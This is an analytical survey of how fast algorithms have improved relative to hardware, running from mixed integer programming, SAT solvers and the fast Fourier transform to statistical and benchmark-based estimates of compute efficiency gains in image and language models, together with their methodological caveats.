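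| Mixed integer, same machine | Koch and colleagues | 2001–2020 | 50 | 1.22 |

Between 1991 and 2007, mixed integer programming improved either much faster than Moore's law (a factor of 1.41 per year) or more slowly, depending on whose method is used to measure it. Ho and colleagues summarize the literature on algorithms as showing progress that is often equivalent to doubling the available compute every one to two years. Koch and colleagues measured a slower 50-fold gain, with one doubling every three and a half years.

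Another way to compare software with hardware is to run new software on an old computer and old software on a new one. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider did this in 2020 for Boolean satisfiability (SAT), the problem of finding true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. Ho and colleagues report that 2019 solvers on hardware from around 1999 solved about as many problems as solvers from the early 2000s on 2019 hardware, so software and hardware had contributed about equally. For mixed integer programming, Bixby estimates that modern software on a 1991 machine would beat 1991 software on a modern machine by a factor of about 300, but his estimate uses the version-by-version method, which gives the highest figures.

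Grace's survey is older and rougher but covers more fields, including chess, Go, factoring large numbers, physics simulations and machine learning. She concludes that algorithms contributed 50 to 100 percent as much as hardware. For example, chess programs gained about 50 Elo rating points a year over four decades, and perhaps half of that came from faster computers. She could not separate the contributions of algorithms and hardware for factoring. The largest number factored grew by about 5.5 digits a year, but the computing time used for each record had grown about 10,000-fold since 1990.

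Grace trusts competitions more than retrospective examples, because the organizers choose the problems before anyone knows which ones solvers will get better at. The two kinds of evidence differ widely in her SAT data. She summarizes the improvement in competitions between 2007 and 2011 as 5 to 15 percent a year, though one of her tables shows solution times for industrial and handcrafted problems falling by 19 percent a year. In a list that a researcher had compiled to illustrate progress, the solution time for one problem fell from 1,805 seconds in 1994 to 0.11 seconds in 1996.

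### Why progress comes in steps

Algorithm families in Sherry and Thompson's survey improved an average of only 1.44 times after their first algorithm. A problem whose best algorithm took n³ steps had a 1.55 percent chance each year of getting one that took n² steps, so the average wait was about 65 years.

The maximum subarray problem shows how an average can hide uneven progress. The task is to find the stretch of neighboring numbers in a list that has the largest sum. Ulf Grenander posed it in 1977 with a method that took n³ steps for a list of n numbers. Within two years researchers had reduced this to n² and then to n log n, and in 1982 Kadane found a method that takes n steps. For a list of a million numbers, the count fell from 10¹⁸ steps to 10⁶. The gain averages 87 percent a year from 1977 to 2021, more than twice the rate of Moore's law, but all of it came in the first five years.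 No further improvement of this kind is possible, because any method has to read every number at least once.

Grace found instead that most improvements were small and the curves were fairly smooth from year to year. She mostly looked at whole programs, which combine many techniques. Averaging over many problems also smooths the curve, as Hernandez and Brown point out about the solver data. According to Koch and colleagues, a single hard problem tends to become solvable through a new algorithm, then software and hardware both speed it up for a while, and once it is easy, nearly all further gains come from hardware. In one of Bixby's examples, a supply-chain problem, the 1997 version of CPLEX worked through 489,870 branches and the 2007 version needed only 12, which left little to save by cutting branches further.

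Solver developers can also use up a stock of ideas. Bixby dates a new generation of mixed integer solvers to 1998, when developers worked through a backlog of theory that had built up since the 1950s. Koch and colleagues say that each new idea now helps a smaller share of problems, although solvers still improve noticeably with every release.

None of these records shows the steadily rising rate that a double exponential requires. Sherry and Thompson found that researchers improved 34 percent of the known algorithm families in the 1970s and a smaller share in later decades. They suggest that some algorithms were already optimal, that the easy ideas had already been used, or that researchers had moved on to approximate methods.

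### The Fourier transform and proven limits

For some problems, mathematicians have proved that no algorithm can use fewer than a certain number of steps. The classic example is sorting by comparison. A list of n items can be in n! different orders, and each comparison at best halves the number of orders still possible, so any method needs at least log₂(n!) comparisons in the worst case. For 1,000 items, that minimum is 8,530, and merge sort, which dates from the 1940s, never needs more than 8,977.

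The Fourier transform had no general proof of this kind until November 2026. It converts n samples of a signal, such as a sound recording, into the strengths of n frequencies. Each output is a weighted sum of all n samples, so the direct method takes about n² operations, or 1.1 trillion for 2²⁰ samples (about a million). In 1965, James Cooley and John Tukey published the fast Fourier transform. It separates the even-numbered samples from the odd-numbered ones, transforms each half, and combines the results in about n operations. Each half is split in the same way until only single samples remain. This takes log₂ n rounds of about n operations each, or 21 million operations for the same 2²⁰ samples, about 52,000 times fewer than the direct method.

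For the next 61 years, nobody found a method whose operation count grew more slowly than n log n. Then in October 2026, OpenAI published AI-generated algorithms that needed very slightly fewer operations, as Scott Aaronson described in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026). Andreas Maier reports in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims...* (December 2026) that on November 24, OpenAI proved that about n√(log n) operations are enough, and that no linear circuit can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Linear circuits are the standard model for this problem, and each step in one only multiplies earlier values by fixed constants and adds them. A computer has checked the proof in Lean, a language for writing formal proofs.

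For a million samples, log₂ n is about 20 and its square root is about 4.5, so the new method saves a factor of about 4.5, ignoring constant factors. For a billion samples, it saves a factor of about 5.5. If each of its operations took five times as long, a million-sample transform would become slower. Even without that overhead, a 4.5-fold improvement over 61 years is growth of 2.5 percent a year, while Moore's law would give a more than billion-fold improvement over the same period.

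Extrapolating from the jump of 1965 would have given badly wrong forecasts, and the six decades of standstill did not show that n log n was the limit. The new lower bound does show this for linear circuits, where only constant factors are left to gain. It does not cover programs that accept an approximate answer or that exploit a signal in which most frequencies are absent. Training a language model is more like those cases, because it has no exact answer and text is full of patterns to exploit, so a similar limit would be hard even to state.

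## Statistical estimates for image and language models, 2012 to 2023

Between 2020 and 2024, three teams estimated how quickly the training compute neural networks need to reach a given level of performance has fallen, first for image recognition and then for language. They found halving times of about 16, 9 and 8 months, all shorter than the 24-month doubling time of Moore's law.

### Retraining networks to AlexNet's accuracy

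Hernandez and Brown used AlexNet as their baseline. This image-recognition network set off the current wave of interest in neural networks in 2012. They measured accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs that includes 1.28 million for training. AlexNet's five highest-ranked labels included the right one for 79.1 percent of the test images. They took open-source versions of 15 other networks, trained nearly all of them from scratch, and counted the operations each needed to reach that accuracy.

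AlexNet needed 90 passes through the training images, at 0.77 billion operations per image. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed 4 passes at 0.39 billion. Both used the same number of images, so the computation needed for training fell by a factor of (90 × 0.77)/(4 × 0.39), or 44, over seven years, halving about every 16 months. Moore's law would have brought an 11-fold improvement over the same period.

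Only five networks set a new record for low compute. The total saving in compute is the saving in passes over the training images multiplied by the saving in operations per image.

| Network | Year | Saving in passes | Saving in operations per image | Total saving over AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet v1 | 2017 | 8.2 | 1.35 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 2017 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 21 |
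| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 2019 | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

GoogLeNet's record for reaching AlexNet's accuracy with the least compute stood for about three years. Networks released during that time, such as ResNet-50, could reach higher accuracy than GoogLeNet but needed more compute to match AlexNet.

Small experimental choices also affect the measured savings. The learning rate sets how much each training step changes the parameters, and developers lower it as training goes on. When Hernandez and Brown lowered it smoothly instead of in sudden drops, the measured savings often rose two- to fourfold. AlexNet had nearly reached its final accuracy after 62 passes through the training data, and stopping there would have reduced the measured saving from 44-fold to 30-fold.

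Other tasks gave different rates. The compute needed to match ResNet-50, a harder target, halved every 17 months. In English-to-French translation, the transformer, introduced in 2017, matched a 2014 system with 61 times less compute, a halving time of six months. Nearly all large language models since then have used the transformer architecture. Compute requirements fell even faster in the games of Go and Dota, but a single research group made each of these gains in a year or less.

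### Separating the effect of time from the effect of compute

The measured rate of algorithmic progress can depend heavily on the accuracy target. Early networks can reach an easy target with a little more compute, so later methods seem to save little, but they might never reach a hard one, which makes the saving look enormous. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) estimated how long it took for the compute needed to reach a given accuracy to halve, counting only a network's first guess. The halving time was 7.7 months for 60 percent accuracy, 6.7 months for 80 percent and 0.67 months for 88 percent.

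They avoided choosing a target by fitting one formula to all their networks at once, using data that built on an earlier collection of ImageNet results. The formula gives a network's accuracy, P, as the product of two terms:

P = σ(C) × σ(D)

C = α₁ + α_year × (year − 2012) + α_compute × log(compute)

D = β₁ + β_year × (year − 2012) + β_data × log(images)

The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, so a shortage of either compute or data is enough to keep accuracy low. Comparing networks from the same year that used different amounts of compute shows how much compute contributes, while comparing networks from different years that used similar amounts shows how much better methods contribute.

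The fit gave α_year = 0.159 and α_compute = 0.154. Each year therefore adds 0.159 to C, while doubling the compute adds 0.154 × ln 2, or 0.107. Better methods thus add as much to C in 0.107/0.159 years, or about eight months, as doubling the compute does. Erdil and Besiroglu repeated the fit on random resamples of their data and got an average of 8.95 months, with a 95 percent interval from 3.55 to 25.4 months. At the slow end of that interval, progress is no faster than Moore's law. Erdil and Besiroglu found no clear sign that better methods had also reduced the number of images needed.

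They also estimated how much algorithms, compute and data each contributed to the improvement between pairs of networks. They changed the year, the compute and the data from the old network's values to the new one's, one at a time, and averaged each factor's contribution over all six possible orders. These averages are called Shapley values in game theory. Algorithms accounted for 25 to 70 percent of the improvement and compute for 30 to 55 percent. Algorithms' share was largest in the early years, at 71 percent between AlexNet and ResNeXt-101.

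Erdil and Besiroglu give two reasons why they found faster progress than Hernandez and Brown. One is that AlexNet's accuracy is an easy target. The other is that retraining old networks with modern software may give those networks the benefit of later improvements. Hernandez and Brown's copy of AlexNet did benefit to some extent, since it had better starting parameters than the original. Erdil and Besiroglu also mention faster software libraries, but these should matter little, because both teams mainly counted operations and a faster library does the same operations in less time.

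Erdil and Besiroglu assumed a constant rate of progress because they had too few networks, most of them from the later years, to estimate the rate for each year separately. They warn readers not to conclude from their results that the pace of innovation was constant.

### The estimate for language models

Ho and colleagues, including Erdil and Besiroglu, applied the same approach to language. They collected more than 400 language models from about 200 papers and tested 25 models themselves. The analysis needed each model's test score, date, number of parameters and training text size, which they had for 231 models. They used at most three models per paper in the main fit so that a few papers would not dominate.

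The scores measure how well each model predicted text from three standard collections: WikiText-2 and WikiText-103, which consist of Wikipedia articles, and Penn Treebank. Researchers had used these collections for years and usually reported perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 10 means the model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens.

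Ho and colleagues took DeepMind's scaling law and replaced the parameters N and the training tokens D with effective amounts that grow with the calendar year, Y:

N_eff = N × e^(α′(Y − Y₀))

D_eff = D × e^(β′(Y − Y₀))

Here Y₀ is a reference year. A model with a billion parameters counts as a larger model if it was trained later, because better methods get more out of each parameter. The scaling law then becomes

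L = E + (A/N^α) × e^(−α_year(Y − Y₀)) + (B/D^β) × e^(−β_year(Y − Y₀))

where α_year is α times α′ and β_year is β times β′. In the version they preferred, E is zero, because their data were too noisy to estimate it well.

The fit gave α = 0.068, α_year = 0.004, β = 0.040 and β_year = 0.036. Effective parameters grew at a continuous rate of 0.004/0.068, or about 0.06 a year, and effective data at 0.036/0.040, or 0.90 a year. Compute is proportional to parameters times data, so the two rates add up to 0.96, and effective compute doubled every ln 2/0.96 years, or 8.7 months. Resampling the data gave a median doubling time of 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. Ho and colleagues rounded this to about 8 months, with an interval of 5 to 14.

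By these estimates, nearly all the progress was in the use of data, but the split is unreliable. Neither yearly term is significantly different from zero by itself. In the resampled fits, one term tends to rise when the other falls, and only their combined effect is clearly positive.

The formula also can't separate better use of data from better data. Ho and colleagues cite a case in which adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text to the training data of a GPT-3 replica cut its perplexity on WikiText from 8.27 to 5.59. They estimate that a year of algorithmic progress lowers perplexity by about 10 percent, so this change was equivalent to nearly four years of progress. They think this problem affected only a few of their models.

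### Choosing among ninety versions

Ho and colleagues tried 15 formulas. Some allowed progress only in parameters or only in data, some had separate rates for each text collection, and one gave transformers their own exponents. They fitted each formula with six settings of a penalty that keeps coefficients small, for a total of 90 versions.

They compared the versions by cross-validation, leaving out each language model in turn, fitting the formula to the others, and predicting the missing model's score. Their preferred version had an average squared error of 0.0486. Another version had an error of 0.0485 but needed two more coefficients. Formulas with no algorithmic progress had errors of at least 0.063, about 30 percent higher. A model's date therefore helps predict its score even when its size and the amount of training text are known, which is good evidence that methods or data improved.

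The halving time was less certain than the finding that progress had occurred. The ten best versions together gave a median of 7.8 months, with an interval from 1.5 to 17.6 months. A formula that used only total compute, without separating parameters from data, gave a halving time of one to five months, but Ho and colleagues rejected it because it predicted so badly.

They also used a simpler method, looking for later models that matched a well-known older one and comparing how much compute each had used. The halving time was 14.9 months for models at the level of Megatron-LM, 5.9 months for GPT-2 and 6.9 months for Gopher. These figures roughly support the eight-month estimate, but they also show that the result depends on the choice of target, as it does for images.

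### How much came from compute and how much from the transformer

Projected from 2014 to 2023, the trend amounts to a 22,000-fold saving in compute. Physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same period, so effective compute grew about 22 billion-fold. Measured in doublings, roughly three-fifths of that growth came from physical compute.

The 22,000-fold estimate is based on a halving time of about 7.5 months. A halving time of 8.4 months would give only about 7,400-fold. Ho and colleagues found no saving as large as 10,000-fold between actual models in their data. Gundlach and colleagues have since retrained old and new architectures, and they attribute much of the total to larger training runs.

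Shapley values give compute and training data an even larger role, attributing 60 to 95 percent of the improvement in language models to them and 5 to 40 percent to algorithms. Algorithms accounted for about 41 percent of the improvement from a 2012 recurrent network, which reads text one token at a time, to a 2016 network with better memory. Their share was about 5 percent from an early transformer in 2018 to GPT-2 in 2019. Ho and colleagues think the share most likely fell because developers began to increase compute much faster, so the drop does not show that algorithmic progress slowed down.

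"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" measured the transformer's contribution by adding a factor to the formula that could lower the loss of the 103 transformers in the data relative to the 127 other models. The factor lowered the loss by 4.6 percent. Because the fitted loss falls slowly with compute, an older architecture would need 7.2 times as much compute to make up the difference, with an interval from 3.3 to 45.7 times. A later revision changed the figure to 9.6 times, or about two years of progress at the average rate. On this estimate, the transformer contributed between a fifth and a quarter of total progress, counted in doublings.

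To check whether progress had been as fast without the transformer, Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to the older architectures alone. The central estimate was 8.8 months, but the interval was so wide that it included negative values, which would mean methods got worse.

They estimated the effect of one other advance separately. In 2022, DeepMind researchers found that developers had been building models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. Correcting this reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.75 for a model the size of GPT-2 and by a factor of 4 for one the size of PaLM, a much larger Google model. The formula can't represent this difference because it assumes that a year's progress saves the same proportion of compute at every scale.

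### The constant rate is built into the formula

The formula fitted to language models assumes exponential progress, so the fit could not have shown that progress is exponential. The year appears only in the formula's two exponential terms, so effective parameters and effective data each grow by a constant factor every year. Fitting the formula only estimates the size of those factors.

The halving time alone can't rule out a single large jump instead of steady progress. Suppose that algorithms improved just once between 2012 and 2023, by a factor of 1,000 in the middle of 2017. If the models' dates were evenly spread and the effect of compute was already known, a straight line fitted to the logarithm of efficiency would show efficiency rising by a factor of 2.6 a year. That is a halving time of 8.8 months, almost the same as the one Ho and colleagues found. However, a jump that large would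 conflict with their estimate for the transformer.

Cross-validation could not have exposed such a pattern, because none of the 15 formulas includes a sudden jump in efficiency or a steadily rising rate of efficiency growth. Two allow the scaling exponents to change over time. When a formula included only this kind of progress, it predicted about as badly as the formulas with no progress.

Ho and colleagues tested for a single change in the rate of progress. They allowed one rate before a cutoff year and another after it, and tried each year from 2016 to 2020 as the cutoff. The halving time was shorter after every cutoff, but only the difference at the start of 2017 was large. They conclude that there is no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up, and no clear sign of a slowdown after the transformer appeared.

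The test could easily have missed a moderate change, because there are few data from before 2017. If progress accelerated as slowly as hardware does in Kurzweil's curve, the rate would rise by only 14 percent in eleven years, while the upper end of the interval for the halving time is three times the lower end. The data are therefore compatible with both a constant rate and a slow double exponential.

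### A wider interval in the published version

In the version of the paper published at the NeurIPS conference in 2024, Ho and colleagues still estimate a halving time of about 8 months, but with more uncertainty. Their 90 percent interval is 2 to 22 months, which corresponds to yearly factors of 64 to 1.5. The earlier interval was narrower, at 5 to 14 months, even though it was a 95 percent interval, which should be wider than a 90 percent one for the same estimate.

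Much of the extra width comes from differences between formulas. The preferred formula alone now gives a halving time of 6.1 months, with a 90 percent interval from 3.3 to 11.3 months. The different formulas together give a median of 7.5 months and a range from 1.7 to 22.5 months. Ho and colleagues are skeptical of the fastest rates. The slowest rate is barely above the 1.41-fold yearly growth of Moore's law, so the claim that language models have improved much faster than chips relies on estimates near the middle of the range.

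### Whitfill's objection about better developers

All of these formulas assume that developers have equally good methods in any given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that some developers have better methods, and that developers take the quality of their methods into account when choosing how much compute and data to use. If the quality of methods is correlated with the amount of compute and data, their effects will be confused in the estimates.

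As a simplified example that considers only data, suppose that developers typically double their training text every year and that better methods get 1.5 times as much out of each token as the year before. Effective data then triple every year, and the correct estimate of algorithmic progress is 1.5-fold a year.

Now suppose that every year one developer has methods twice as good as its rival's but trains on a quarter as much text. The rival has four times the text but only twice the effective data. A statistician who assumes that their methods are equally good will conclude that doubling effective data requires four times as much text, when it really requires twice as much. By the same reasoning, the statistician will conclude that the yearly tripling of effective data requires nine times as much text. Since the text only doubles each year, the statistician will attribute the remaining factor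 of 4.5 to algorithms, which is three times the true factor of 1.5.

The estimate is too low if the developer with the better methods trains on four times as much text as its rival. It then has eight times the effective data, and the statistician attributes all of this to the extra text. A tripling of effective data then looks like the effect of 2.08 times as much text. Since the text has doubled, the statistician attributes only a factor of 1.04 to algorithms. True progress of 50 percent a year can therefore appear as 350 percent or as 4 percent.

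Whitfill proved that the bias has these directions under mild conditions and used a simulation to see how large it could be. The simulation used the real dates and dataset sizes from Ho and colleagues' data but artificial losses, generated with true progress set at 45 percent a year. The average estimate was 16.5 percent when the correlation between the quality of methods and dataset size was 0.5, and 93 percent when it was −0.5. The exact figures depend on how much methods vary between developers, which Whitfill had to assume.

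It is unclear which way the estimates are biased in practice. Companies with the largest datasets may also have the best engineers, which would make the estimates too low. But a company with better methods may need less data to stay ahead of its rivals and choose to save the money, which would make the estimates too high.

Whitfill offers one piece of evidence that these estimates are too high. In controlled experiments, where methods stay fixed, the exponent for data is about 0.37, but Ho and colleagues estimate it at 0.04. If selection made their exponent nine times too small, their estimated rate of progress could be nine times too high. Dividing it by nine would leave growth of about 11 percent a year, far below Moore's law. Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate and says the exponents could differ for many other reasons.

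Much of the gap probably comes from E, the loss that no model can remove, which the formula from the controlled experiments includes and Ho and colleagues' preferred formula sets to zero. Fitting a curve that levels off above zero with a formula that has no floor gives a much smaller exponent. With the DeepMind constants, making a small model and its training text ten times larger lowers the loss by 17 percent, and a second tenfold increase lowers it by 10 percent. Ho and colleagues' exponents imply a reduction of 9 to 15 percent for each tenfold increase. The two formulas roughly agree on how much larger models and more text lower the loss over this range, despite their very different exponents, so the ninefold gap is weak evidence of selection bias.

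The general objection still applies. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho accepts that the assumption of equal methods was "clearly false" and calls Whitfill's argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". The published interval of 2 to 22 months does not reflect this uncertainty, because every formula used to calculate it relies on the same assumption.

Selection could also distort comparisons over time. If the developers with the best methods started to spend more than everyone else after 2018, for example, the later estimates would be too low, and steady progress would look like a slowdown. Whitfill suggests running experiments that assign compute or algorithms at random, or finding cases in which a developer's compute budget changed for reasons unrelated to the quality of its methods.

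## Estimates from the benchmark scores of recent models

The estimates for 2012 to 2023 are mostly based on how well models label images or predict text. Since 2023, researchers have tested enough language models on mathematics, science and programming to measure progress on those tasks directly. The simplest method is to choose a score and find the first model that reached it, then each later model that reached it with less training compute than any before. The slope of a straight line fitted to the logarithm of these models' training compute against release date gives the yearly reduction in the compute needed to reach that score.

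This method measures catch-up progress in the broad sense. It needs no formula for how compute, data and time combine, but each line depends on only a few models.

### Estimates of 16-fold and 60-fold a year

Scher used this method in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. He used Epoch AI's estimates of training compute and scores from the Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks published by the independent tester Artificial Analysis. He left out models whose compute estimates were too uncertain and drew a line for every fifth point on the index.

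| Score | Models that reached it | Models on the line | Period of the line | Yearly saving in compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80 | 7 | Mar 2023–Aug 2025 | 16-fold |
| 10 | 67 | 3 | Mar 2023–Apr 2024 | 70-fold |
| 15 | 57 | 6 | Mar 2023–Jul 2025 | 11-fold |
| 20 | 51 | 8 | Mar 2023–Jul 2025 | 9-fold |
| 25 | 39 | 7 | Jul 2024–Jul 2025 | 210-fold |
| 30 | 31 | 5 | Dec 2024–Sep 2025 | 17-fold |
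| 35 | 30 | 5 | Jan 2025–Sep 2025 | 26-fold |
| 40 | 22 | 6 | Jan 2025–Sep 2025 | 16-fold |
| 45 | 15 | 6 | Feb 2025–Sep 2025 | 30,000-fold |
| 50 | 10 | 2 | Aug 2025–Sep 2025 | 2-fold |
| 55 | 6 | 2 | Aug 2025–Sep 2025 | 11-fold |
| 60 | 3 | 2 | Aug 2025–Sep 2025 | 6-fold |

The median saving is 16-fold a year, a halving time of about three months. Scher also calculated a weighted mean of the slopes, which gives a 57-fold saving a year and a halving time of two months. He chose the weights by judgment. He gave the lowest scores less weight because developers rarely build or test very weak models any more, and he gave scores of 50 and above no weight.

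Most of the gap between the two estimates comes from the line at 45 points, which shows a saving of 30,000-fold a year, extrapolated from less than seven months of data. Without that line, the weighted mean would fall from 57-fold to about 25-fold, while the median would hardly change.

The lines also share many models, because a model that scores 45 has also reached 40, 35 and every lower level. GPT-4, which scored 21.5, is the starting point for the four lowest lines. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, scored 8.3, but it is missing because Epoch AI has no compute estimate for it. If it used less compute than GPT-4, as seems likely, including it would make the 5-point line less steep.

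To test how much each model affected the estimates, Scher removed the models one at a time and redrew the lines. The estimated saving per year ranged from 8-fold to 33-fold at 20 points, and from 1.15-fold to 10-million-fold at 10 points, where only three models determine the line.

Errors in the compute estimates tend to exaggerate progress, because the method always selects the model with the lowest estimate. If someone underestimates a model's compute by a factor of ten, the model looks like a breakthrough and sets the trend, while a model with an overestimate usually isn't selected. An early version of the analysis gave compute savings of about 200-fold a year, until Scher found that the estimates for a couple of models were wrong.

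He also compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Seven and a half months later, Qwen3-30B-A3B did better with 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP, an 11-fold reduction, or about 47-fold a year. However, part of this saving in training came with more expensive inference, because the newer model reasons at length before it answers. It produced about seven times as much text during the tests, and Scher estimates that running it through the index cost about $38, compared with $3.40 for the older model.

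After considering other evidence, including slower declines in the price of inference, Scher put his overall estimate of catch-up progress at 20-fold a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

### The objection about Grok 3 and Llama 3.1

A commenter on the post argued that two wasteful models drove its results: Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3. Many people think their developers made up for inefficient methods by using enormous amounts of compute. When a wasteful model is the first to reach a score, the next ordinary model to reach it looks like a great advance in efficiency. For example, Grok 3 is the first model on the 45-point line. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet about a week later, and it reached the same level with far less compute, but nobody had made training that much more efficient in a week.

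Scher repeated the analysis without the two models. The weighted mean fell from 57-fold to 44-fold a year, and the median stayed at 16-fold. The critic conceded that the original claim was wrong, but thought that removing two models had lowered the mean a lot, and preferred the median.

The critic also suggested separate estimates for catching up with wasteful models and with efficient ones, since a single average describes neither. That would be hard with public data. For example, OpenAI's o1 would have been the first model at Grok 3's level and may have used less compute, but there is no good estimate of its compute.

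Scher and the critic ended up making similar predictions. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model, had scored 65.9 on the index in September 2025 after training with about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher predicted that a year later, developers could reach 65 with a twentieth of that compute, and the critic predicted about a thirteenth. Both thought catch-up progress was faster than threefold a year, though the critic expected benchmark scores to overstate it. Scher expected the tests in the index to change over time, so the two predictions could be tested only with scores on the 2025 version.

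### Putting 38 benchmarks on one scale

Most benchmarks become too easy within a few years, which makes it hard to follow one score for long. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, addressed this by putting models and benchmarks on a single scale. They fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. The function σ again converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and a model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent. Two models that never took the same test can be compared if enough other models took both of their tests. On this scale, GPT-4's ability is 1.60 and GPT-5's is 2.65.

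A second formula connects ability with training compute, F:

C = k × ln(F) + b

Here k measures how much ability rises with compute, and b measures the quality of the methods and data. To estimate k, Ho, Denain and colleagues needed families of models that differ in training compute but share a training recipe. They had enough data for only three families, Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models each. The average k was 0.168, so ten times as much compute adds about 0.39 to a model's ability. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed to reach a given ability therefore falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

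The result depends heavily on those 12 Llama models. Llama 2 has a k of 0.20 and gives a fourfold saving, while Llama 3.1 has a k of 0.12 and gives a 20-fold saving. A lower k gives a larger saving because, if extra compute adds little ability, better methods and data must account for more of the improvement. Together, the 95 percent intervals for the three families run from 1-fold (no progress) to 50-fold.

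Ho, Denain and colleagues checked the estimate in several other ways.

| Method | Yearly saving in compute |
|---|---|
| Main estimate, with k from three Llama families | 6-fold |
| Distilled models and a Qwen family added | 5-fold |
| k estimated from all models together | 2.7-fold or 3.5-fold |
| One regression on compute and release date | 20-fold |
| Lines at a fixed level of ability | 2-fold to 400-fold, median 10-fold |

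Estimating k from all models together probably gives too low a rate of progress. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so the estimate attributes some of the gains from better methods to compute. The two figures in that row differ because one follows the most capable models and the other follows those with the best methods.

The lines at a fixed level of ability use nearly the same method as Scher's and have the same weakness. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well, and used around a fifth of the training compute. If compute fell fivefold every month for a year, the total reduction would be 5¹², or about 240 million-fold. Ho, Denain and colleagues trust their main estimate more for this reason. Scher prefers the lines because he thinks three model families are too few to determine k.

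### An estimate that separates developers

With both methods, differences between companies can look like progress over time. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, estimated the two separately. They used the scores of 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, excluding reasoning models. Their regression includes a separate level of efficiency for each major developer, which partly answers Whitfill's objection about developers with better methods.

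Progress shared by all developers cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 between the first period, which ended in September 2023, and the last, which began in July 2024. The midpoints of these periods are about 19 months apart, so the compute needed fell roughly 3.5-fold a year. The rate does not look steady, because the whole gain had already appeared in the middle period, from October 2023 to June 2024, but the margins of error are too wide to rule out a constant rate.

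Mertens and colleagues also found large differences between models from the same company. After allowing for compute and release date, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency used compute 41 times as effectively as one at the 10th. A line through the models that needed the least compute to reach a given score at each date will tend to reflect unusually efficient models. The least compute that any model needed to score 15 percent fell 50-fold among major developers, and 8,000-fold when Mertens and colleagues included small developers.

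### The gain from reasoning models

Part of the recent improvement came from reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI introduced the first, o1, in 2024. Developers train these models by reinforcement learning, which rewards reasoning that leads to good answers. In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated how much more pretraining compute would have been needed to get the same improvement without reasoning training.

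They fitted a curve to the scores and pretraining compute of OpenAI's GPT models and used it to estimate how much compute a model without reasoning training would need to match o1. Dividing this by the compute of GPT-4o, which o1 was probably based on, gave a compute-equivalent gain of about 9 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Across three science and mathematics benchmarks and several pairs of models, the gains ranged from 1 to 100, with a central estimate of about 10.

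Because Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without extended thinking, Ho and Berg could divide the gain, attributing about half to the training and half to thinking longer. Extended thinking made the model produce 10 to 20 times as much text, so the half that came from thinking longer requires extra computation every time someone uses the model. The division assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with only reasoning training added, which Epoch AI considers plausible but not certain.

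The gain also varied by task. About a tenth of the benchmarks Ho and Berg examined showed essentially no improvement. Reasoning helped little with writing fiction or guessing where someone took a photograph, but helped a great deal with competition mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answers during training.

A single gain of this size has a large effect on a trend measured over a short period. If methods otherwise improve threefold a year, one tenfold jump within two years would raise the total improvement from 9-fold to 90-fold, an average of 9.5-fold a year.

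### Training for the test

Benchmark scores overstate progress if developers train models specifically to do well on the tests, or if test questions leak into the training data. Both problems inflate the scores of recent models more. Ho, Denain and colleagues looked for this effect by comparing benchmarks that leading laboratories report in their publicity with benchmarks that they don't. Estimated abilities were 0.12 higher on the reported ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With their average k, 0.12 is equivalent to about a doubling of training compute. If the whole difference had arisen in one year, it would reduce that year's saving from sixfold to threefold.

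The estimates depend more on which skills the benchmarks test. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) reports that the number of parameters a model needs for a given benchmark score halves about every three months. Training compute may not fall at the same rate, because a developer can also improve a small model by training it on more text. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested the law on recall of facts, using 100 models with downloadable weights from September 2023 to June 2026. Under the law, scores at a given number of parameters should have risen by about 15 percentage points a year, but the measured rise was indistinguishable from zero. Newer small models reason much better than older ones of the same size, but they don't seem to store more facts.

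### Compute that the estimates leave out

Distillation makes it unclear which training compute to count. Suppose a company trains a large model with 10²⁵ FLOP and then uses its outputs to train a small one, which reaches the same score with 10²³ FLOP. The usual estimates count only the small model's training, which gives a 100-fold saving. If the large model's training is included, the small model took slightly more compute than the large one. Only developers who can use the large model's outputs get the 100-fold saving.

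For example, the 50-fold fall that Mertens and colleagues found among major developers ends with Minitron 4B, which Nvidia made by cutting down a larger model and retraining it on the original's outputs.

Scher includes distilled models because developers who are catching up can learn from existing models. Ho, Denain and colleagues leave distilled models out of their main estimate because they want to know what compute achieves at the frontier. Including them lowered the estimated saving only from sixfold to fivefold, which suggests that the known distilled models have little effect on their result. But companies often don't disclose distillation, so some distilled models probably remain in both versions of the estimate.

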